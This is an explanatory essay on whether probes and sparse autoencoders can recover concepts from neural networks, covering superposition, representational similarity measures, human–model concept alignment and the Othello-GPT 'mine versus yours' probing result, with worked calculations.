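# Can probes and sparse autoencoders recover concepts from models that do not represent the world as human language does?

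## How the two tools work, and four ways a model can differ from human language

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are interpretability methods for finding out which concepts a neural network represents. A concept here is a distinction that a person or a model can draw and use, whether or not it has a name. Examples include the difference between French and other text, and whatever a chess program tracks when it rates one quiet position above another. Both methods work on the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. A probe tests for a concept that people have already labelled. An SAE needs no labels, but it assumes that concepts take a particular form, and its findings are usually presented as short descriptions in words. These requirements cause little trouble when a model divides up the world as people do, but when it doesn't, researchers can miss the model's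 concepts or mistake a human concept for one of them.

### Activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear step (commonly replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the new list on. Each position in the list is a neuron. An activation is the whole list that the network computes at one layer for one input position. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activation is a list of 512 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 512-dimensional space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls this space "activation space".

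A language model is a network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, explain that the model first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then reads that vector and adds to it, and a final step after the last layer converts the result back into a token. The model's data and output are in human language, but its internal computation uses vectors. Whether those vectors correspond to human words has to be tested by experiment.

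A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. We compute how far an activation extends along it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. In a made-up layer with two neurons, the activation (3, 4) extends 5 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (4, −3) extends 0. If French sentences regularly gave values near 5 and other sentences gave values near 0, this direction would be a good candidate for how the layer stores "French".

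Early evidence that models store concepts this way came from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one fixed step meant "male to female". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew on such cases for what they call the linear representation hypothesis, that models store concepts as directions that add together. For example, if two concepts are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. One reason to expect this is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can detect a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated arrangement would take several layers to decode.

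The hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the problems on one test of king-and-queen analogies but fewer than 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples already count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that it doesn't cover the concept that failed. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend making the claim about one concept at a time and specifying the model, layer and data. This is sensible, but many researchers simply assume the hypothesis to justify their tools.

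### From single neurons to dictionaries

Some neurons stand for a single concept, particularly in image classifiers, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages between web programs) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic, and no useful label fits them.

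One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

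Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with colour. They fit three concepts into two dimensions by giving red, green and blue one arrow each in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart, and represent any colour by adding the arrows in proportion. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) is represented by the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), and no method can tell the two apart from the point alone. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three may be present at once, but then salmon and white can't be represented. This restriction is an example of sparsity, the condition that few concepts are present in any one input. Sparsity is reasonable to expect of text, since a given sentence is about very few of the things that sentences can be about.

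Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements in training. They trained small networks to store five artificial concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the concepts were present most of the time, the networks stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

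A polysemantic neuron in a large model does not necessarily come from superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two concepts are first represented by two neurons, one each, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, although the two directions are still at right angles and so don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to prevent superposition through training. Networks that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time still developed polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that fires for two cases, and whose output is a compromise between them, can lower the overall prediction error more than one that serves a single case perfectly.

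On any of these accounts, the neuron is the wrong unit to study. Researchers instead want a dictionary, which is a list of more directions than there are neurons, with only a few adding up to each activation. Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons, and examined one with 4,096 directions in detail.

### The two tools

To build a probe for French, a researcher collects passages, labels each one as French or not, runs them through the model and records the activation at a chosen layer. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation alone and scores it on passages that weren't used in training. The usual kind, a linear probe, learns one direction and a cut-off along it. A high score means that a simple classifier can recover the information from the activation. A low score doesn't prove that the information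 is missing, because it may be recoverable only by a nonlinear method. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two rare concepts share one number, the first adding 1 to it and the second subtracting 1. Treating positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second recovers both almost perfectly, and fails only when the two occur together and cancel. However, the best linear readout never accounts for more than half of the variation in either concept.

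A sparse autoencoder requires only unlabelled activations, as Cunningham and colleagues (2023) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the activations, and train a second, much smaller network to rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or dictionary feature, has a direction and a strength, and the strength is zero on most inputs. To learn what a feature stands for, someone reads the passages that activate it most strongly, or has a language model read them and propose a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reproduce an example from a dictionary of this kind, in which a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire" is active on mentions of the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish. They also describe the concept as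 an input to a probe, which the researcher must have before starting, and as an output of a sparse autoencoder.

### Decode, isolate, name

Researchers who report finding a concept in a model may mean that they decoded it, isolated it or named it. Decoding a concept means reading its value from the activations by some method. Isolating it means separating it as one unit, so that a single direction, dictionary feature or neuron tracks it and little else. Naming it means saying what the unit is, in words that stay accurate on new inputs. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Decoding covers the lowest two levels, and isolation roughly matches the third, which requires recovering the directions themselves. No level covers naming, so it needs a separate test. Perhaps none should cover it, since a description depends on its reader's vocabulary as well as on the model.

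French text shows how decoding a concept differs from isolating it and naming it. A probe that draws on every neuron in a layer may easily sort French passages from others by adding up many weak clues, such as accents, the word "le" and the names of French towns. This decodes the concept without isolating it. Gurnee and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, set a stricter test by restricting their probes to a few neurons. They tried more than a hundred yes-or-no properties on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and found individual neurons in the middle layers that detect French, which is much closer to isolation. Even a real, separate unit can be named wrongly. For example, a researcher might label a unit "French text" because the passages that activate it most strongly are all French, when it also responds to Latin legal phrases and does not respond to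 French recipes.

Whether the model uses what the researcher found is a separate question at every grade. Millière and Buckner compare a probe's success with throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They cite three conditions for representation from mainstream philosophical theories: the pattern carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can be wrong. An ordinary probe tests only the first. This matters in practice because a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. Lee and colleagues accordingly treat whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it as two claims that need two kinds of evidence.

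Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in an activation by intervention, which means changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off one of their French neurons, the prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters (adjustable weights) and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. So a neuron in the larger model can detect French but contribute very little on its own, possibly because that model holds the same information in several places.

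### Four differences from human language

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes machine and human concepts as two overlapping sets, where M is what the machine represents and H is what people represent. M minus H is therefore what only the machine represents. The paper criticizes interpretability research for trying to force M into the overlap. This is a fair criticism of probing, since a probe's label always comes from H. But the two sets record only which concepts each side has, so they miss cases where a model shares a concept with people but represents it in a different form from human language.

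A model can represent familiar facts with different variables from the ones most people would try first. One example is a network that learned Othello, a board game with black and white discs, from records of moves. Nanda and colleagues, in work that Lee and colleagues review, trained linear probes on this network. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, were 99% accurate. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so the state of the board belongs to the overlap of M and H.

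Engels and colleagues found a different geometry for days of the week, which two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange in a circle. People also know that Monday follows Sunday, so the models again share this content with human language. But a position on a circle takes two numbers to specify, and days on opposite sides can have the same value along any single direction. Researchers use the term "concept manifold" for a curved or multi-dimensional set of activations that together represent one concept. Shi and colleagues caution that this circle lies in a flat plane within activation space, so it does not show that linear methods fail altogether. It is evidence only against the assumption behind most SAEs that each concept has its own single direction.

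Some concepts may have no human word at all, and these are the most obvious members of M minus H. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, could discover an important chemical structure that people might not understand at first. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Whether this kind of search makes sense depends on how one defines a concept. Peng and colleagues tie concepts to descriptions in natural language, which suits their purpose but excludes any concept that nobody can yet describe. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They test whether one agent can pass the concept to another, which doesn't require a word for it. They also count new connections between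 known concepts as machine knowledge, so M minus H can include things that a person could explain in a paragraph but has never had reason to name.

A model can also differ from human language by reasoning in steps that are not text, which removes words people would normally expect to read. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Asked how many legs three spiders and two dogs have in total, such a model might write that the spiders have 24 and the dogs have 8 before it answers 32, and each token it writes becomes input for what follows. In latent reasoning, the model passes a vector to the next step instead, so the 24 is never written down. The number 24 is a familiar concept, but a person who wants to check whether the model got the spiders right has only the vector to examine.

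## How closely learned representations match human concepts

Probes and sparse autoencoders are more useful the more a model's concepts overlap with human ones. Researchers estimate this overlap by comparing the activations of different networks on the same inputs, or by giving people and models the same judgement to make and comparing their answers.

### The two measurements

Comparing activations neuron by neuron makes no sense, because two models may have different numbers of neurons and nothing ties the seventh neuron of one to the seventh of the other. Researchers instead compare how each model arranges a set of inputs. For each model they fill in a square table, in which the entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of the two activations (multiply them entry by entry and add the products). They then shift the numbers so that every row and column averages zero, and measure how well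 the two tables agree. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, define in essence as

CKA(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A and B are the two centred tables, ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's activations changes none of the dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. Two models can therefore score 1 even if one has a separate neuron for French and the other spreads French over hundreds of neurons.

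Nearest-neighbour overlap is a looser measure. For each input, researchers list the k closest inputs (often ten) in each model and compute the fraction that the two lists share, then average this fraction over all inputs. The overlap can be high even if the distances differ between the models, as long as the same inputs are closest.

Comparisons with people usually rely on the odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in an example from *VICE* (2022), and picks the one least like the other two. The public THINGS collection holds 4.7 million such judgements of 1,854 objects, from 12,340 participants according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Researchers can ask a chatbot for its answer. They can also compute an answer from a model's activations by finding the pair of objects with the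 largest dot product and treating the third as the odd one out. Only the computed answer is direct evidence about the activations that probes and SAEs work on.

### Do models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those with better results on a standard set of visual tasks had more nearest neighbours in common. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, even though the language models had learned from text alone. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and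 they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They explain the trend by arguing that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so general-purpose models end up with similar ones. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. Its best solution satisfies

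⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where f(a) is the activation for observation a, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and c is a constant. The similarity of two activations then depends only on how much more often the two things occur together than chance would predict. If each event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these statistics are the same for pictures and for captions, so both networks arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

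Much of the argument since then has been about measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and that this chance level rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score. Larger models can therefore score higher even if they have learned nothing in common. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and set a threshold t that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is (s − t) / (1 − t), or zero if the raw score s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5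 becomes 0.2.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability across 204 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that they converge on how the inputs are arranged overall.

Shi, Han and colleagues think this goes too far. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-scoring pair, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign. They regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) scored two models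 on the neighbours they share, giving less credit to a shared neighbour the more its distance differed between the models. The more strictly they required distances to match, the weaker the trend with model size became, so they agree with Gröger and colleagues about distances.

The size of the test set matters even more. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more candidates for the ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. In a small collection, both models may match a photo of a car with the only other car available. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds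 a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to one per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions of items are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree, and conclude that the models share coarse categories but little fine structure. This seems right, because two identical representations would agree at every scale.

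Even a genuine match may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Presumably, networks of similar design that receive the same text produce similar arrangements even before training. Shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this, because it also removes the similarity that comes from the shared text. However, shared input can't explain why a caption model and a picture model agree, so the finding weakens the case for convergence between language models more than the case for convergence between language and vision. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues for replacing similarity scores with studies of what a representation does within the whole system, which is what interventions are meant to show.

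Most of these experiments compare models with each other and involve people only indirectly. The one exception in Huh and colleagues' paper reproduced an earlier finding that distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often set out to build human-like systems, and that a system built for a narrow job, such as predicting protein structures, may not converge with the rest. People wrote the captions and took the photographs in these experiments, so even perfect agreement would not show what a model learns from data that people had no part in producing.

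### Objects, words and grammar

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared VGG-16, an image classifier, directly with people. They took the 4.7 million human judgements from THINGS and generated 20 million choices from VGG-16's activations on photographs of the same 1,854 objects. From each set, they computed a small number of dimensions and scored every object on each one so that the scores predicted the choices. They required most scores to be near zero and none to be negative, so that a dimension would resemble a property that an object has or lacks. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

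The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, and the best-matching pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. Human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food, whereas the network's were more often about appearance (round, green, stringy) or a mixture. Dimensions that seemed to match also differed. In one pair about animals, some animals scored high on the human dimension but very low on the network's. Cages and wire mesh scored high on the network's dimension, perhaps because they often appear in photographs with animals.

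Mahner and colleagues had also checked their descriptions of the network's dimensions in the usual ways. They asked 12 people to label each dimension from example images, mapped which parts of a picture raised its score, generated pictures to maximize it, and edited colours, shapes and backgrounds to see whether the score changed as expected. These checks largely supported the labels. Only the comparison with the human dimensions revealed the discrepancies, and researchers who study a model's features rarely have a human counterpart to compare them with.

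Language models seem to do better. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the same objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, a model that also accepts images. From these choices they derived 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret. The dimensions also corresponded to patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. This is good evidence that the models' answers have a human-like structure, but weaker evidence that their activations do, because the dimensions were derived from the answers. Mahner and colleagues found many cases in which people and the network made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions.

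The choice of task can also matter. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which people compared 30 items in triplets. A three-dimensional arrangement of the items predicted 75% of the held-out human choices, matching the rate at which people agree with each other. Different tasks revealed much the same structure in people but not in the language models of that time, so a researcher could have drawn different conclusions about the same model's concepts depending on the task.

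Larger models' representations are not reliably more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision models and found that size and architecture had almost no effect on agreement with human judgements, while training data and objective had a large effect. The models represented food and animals well but did poorly on royal and sports-related objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared 77 language models and also found that the number of parameters made little difference. Models trained to follow instructions were among the closest to people. Muttenthaler and colleagues considerably improved the match in vision models by learning a linear transformation of the activations from one set of human judgements and applying it to others. So the information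 people use was often present in the activations, but weighted differently than in human judgements. A linear probe can recover such information, but its success doesn't show that the concept has as much weight in the model's representations as it does in people's.

Agreement also varies with the kind of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched the human ratings closely on properties such as emotion, but much less closely on how things feel, taste or look and how people handle them. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and part of the gain was associated with GPT-4's training on images.

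The strongest evidence for a match inside a language model concerns grammar. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, to find features that track number, gender and tense. Many of the features were active for the same grammatical concept across several languages. When the researchers removed only these multilingual features, classifiers for the concepts fell to almost chance level in every language tested. They could also change a chosen grammatical property of a translation by changing the features. These interventions show that the models use concepts that traditional grammar names. But the researchers chose those concepts in advance, so we can't tell from this result how much of the models' knowledge of grammar falls outside the traditional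 categories.

### Distinctions that people do not make

Some of the patterns a network learns are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered ordinary photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but an image classifier mistook each one for the next class on a list. They relabelled every picture with this wrong class and trained a new network only on these pictures. To a person, the training set would have looked like cats labelled as deer and dogs labelled as frogs. Even so, the new network gave the right class for about 44% of unaltered test pictures, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It can only have learned this from the faint patterns that the alterations added, so those patterns must also occur in unaltered pictures and help predict their correct class.

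Later work narrowed the claim. In a published discussion of the paper the same year, Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a classifier without carrying any useful pattern, so some adversarial examples are just errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found the patterns largely useless to networks with other training objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns may therefore reflect the training objective more than the world. Either way, they are a problem for interpretability, because a probe needs a label and nobody would think to label a pattern they can't see.

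Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the opposite failure, in which people notice a difference that the model doesn't. They adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activation at a chosen layer as a natural picture or sound. If the model discarded the same details as human perception, people should recognize the result. For the late layers of most models, people could hardly recognize the results, but the models still classified them as they had the originals. A probe on that layer would also give the same reading for both, so it might report "dog" for what looks to a person like static. Other networks mostly failed to recognize the results too, which suggests that some of the details each model ignores are specific to that model. Training networks to resist the kind of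 alterations that Ilyas and colleagues used made the results easier for people to recognize, although people still recognized them less reliably than the models did.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 words in 34 categories. The models grouped the words into broadly the same categories as people. They were much worse at matching people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues argue that models compress information more aggressively, whereas people keep detail that is useful in varied situations. Much of the comparison used the vectors for single words at the models' input, and later layers might match people better. But Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern between pictures and captions, with agreement on categories and disagreement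 within them.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw almost identical pictures but represent them differently. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. Others learned to draw the same pictures by the standard training method. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could alter one meaningful part of the picture, for example by opening the skull's mouth, whereas in the trained networks such changes tended to distort several parts at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because they split what should be one piece of information into redundant copies, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They suspect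 that large models have the same problem, which comparing outputs would not reveal. If so, searching for one direction per concept may find only one fragment of many. This is still a conjecture, since the evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture.

### Why a high average can leave concepts unmatched

A small calculation shows how two models can score well on CKA while having little in common. Suppose that two made-up models each represent eleven unrelated concepts along directions at right angles. They share one concept, whose strength varies a lot between inputs, with a variance of 10. Each model's other ten concepts have a variance of 1 and no counterpart in the other model. With enough inputs, the score is

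CKA = 10² / (10² + 10 × 1²) = 100 / 110 ≈ 0.91

A probe for any of the ten unshared concepts could be perfect in one model and no better than guessing in the other, even though this score makes the two models' representations look nearly identical. The formula squares the variances, so a few strongly varying concepts dominate the score.

Koepke and colleagues found the same imbalance in real models. They compared vision and language models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using both CKA and a correlation between the rankings of all pairwise distances. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by the rank correlation. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA score. The rank correlation was 0.75 with those three alone and fell to 0.55 as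 the remaining directions were added. Each model ordered the pictures consistently along those remaining directions, so they were not noise.

Averaging over inputs also hides rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one passage out of ten thousand, a test set of 1,024 passages has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such concepts, which are absent from nearly every input. A high similarity score is therefore very weak evidence that people will recognize the thousands of rarely active features in a dictionary.

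### Natural abstractions or alien internals

These measurements bear on an older theoretical dispute about what any capable learner will represent. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. The motion of each molecule in a gas, for example, soon stops mattering to the rest of the room, but the gas's temperature and pressure still matter. Wentworth hypothesizes that almost everything in the world can be summarized by the information that matters far away, that human concepts are mostly such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will learn the same ones. If he is right, most of what matters in a model should have a human label.

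Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the contents of GPT-3 were probably so alien that they would not translate well into human thought even if researchers could read them. A model doesn't have to use human concepts to predict human text.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, has suggested that how closely a model's concepts match human ones depends on how capable the model is. Evan Hubinger reported the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In Olah's account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for clean concepts and use confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and the models become easier to interpret again. Beyond that level, Olah expects interpretability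 to fall as models find useful concepts that people don't have.

The grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues isolated are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that almost nothing inside a language model would translate into human concepts. The object dimensions are also evidence against that reading, though cages can count as animals. But Yudkowsky worries mainly about systems far more capable than GPT-3 and the concepts that govern what they do, and agreement on plural nouns is not much reassurance about those. Researchers in these studies also mostly looked for concepts they already had, so they couldn't have discovered how much of a model's computation relies on other concepts.

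Wentworth's hypothesis fits the evidence well for broad categories but less well for fine distinctions. He could answer that the invisible image patterns are not natural abstractions, since they are largely useless to networks trained in other ways, and that a model may contain much else besides natural concepts. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test and less reassuring to someone using a sparse autoencoder, who has to separate the natural concepts from the rest. A larger problem is that language models learn from human writing, so they could acquire human concepts even if those concepts are not natural for every learner. Systems that learn without human examples, such as AlphaZero, are a better test.

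The evidence for Olah's conjecture is thin. Huh and colleagues found that vision models became more alike as they became more competent, which fits the rising part of his curve. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that larger vision models were hardly more human-like than smaller ones. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better reasoning no longer came with a closer match to vision models. The conjecture is about interpretability, however, and similarity is only a proxy for it. Even a model that shares all its concepts with people may compute with them in an unfamiliar way, as some language models do when they add numbers by rotating points around circles. A proper test would use the same method to measure how accurately people can describe the features of models ranging from weak ones to ones that surpass human experts.

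## What a probe finds when the model uses different variables

A researcher has to choose a probe's labels before she knows which distinctions the model uses, so the two may not match. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, a network in which linear probes could classify discs far better by owner than by colour.

### Training and testing a probe

For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe takes how far the activation x extends along its direction w and adds a number b, which sets the cut-off. It then converts the result into a probability:

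P(yes) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

In the made-up layer with two neurons, suppose the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8) and b is −2.5. The activation (3, 4) gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which becomes a probability of 0.92. The activation (4, −3) gives −2.5, which becomes 0.08.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the logistic loss, which is −log P(correct label) averaged over the labelled examples. A French passage to which the probe assigns a 0.92 probability of being French has a loss of about 0.08, while one assigned a probability of 0.08 has a loss of about 2.5. If there are more than two labels, the probe learns a direction for each, and softmax turns the labels' scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is still −log P(correct label), averaged over the examples.

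A nonlinear probe has a small layer of its own between the activation and the scores:

P = softmax(V · ReLU(U x))

Here U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe combine parts of the activation in ways that a probe reading a single direction cannot.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples means very little, so it has to be tested on new ones. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "car" and "horse", on an image classifier's activations. They used 100 images per concept, and each activation contained far more numbers than that. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, but the average accuracy on new images was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

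### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It can't simply have memorized games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

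To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". The best linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed randomly between black and white for the rest would do almost as well, with an error rate of 23.5%. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, but on about 26% when applied to an untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues concluded that training had produced an essentially nonlinear representation of the board.

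In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. This raised the best accuracy of linear probes from 75% to 99.6%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own network and found nearly the same gap. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks that learned several variants of the game at once.

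The relative labels suit the network because it predicts both players' moves, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent, and the rule is the same for both sides. A network that stores ownership can learn this rule once, instead of learning separate versions for black and white as it would need to if it stored colour.

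### Why a linear probe cannot recover the colour

Suppose that the activation contains two numbers for an occupied square. Let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let r be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". If we write black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is p × r:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | p | r | p × r | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
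| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

On a graph of r against p, these four points are the corners of a square, with the two black points at opposite corners. No straight line separates the black points from the white points.

A linear probe would need numbers a, b and c such that ap + br + c is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. Both can't be true, so no such probe exists. A linear probe can read ownership directly, though, because ownership is r.

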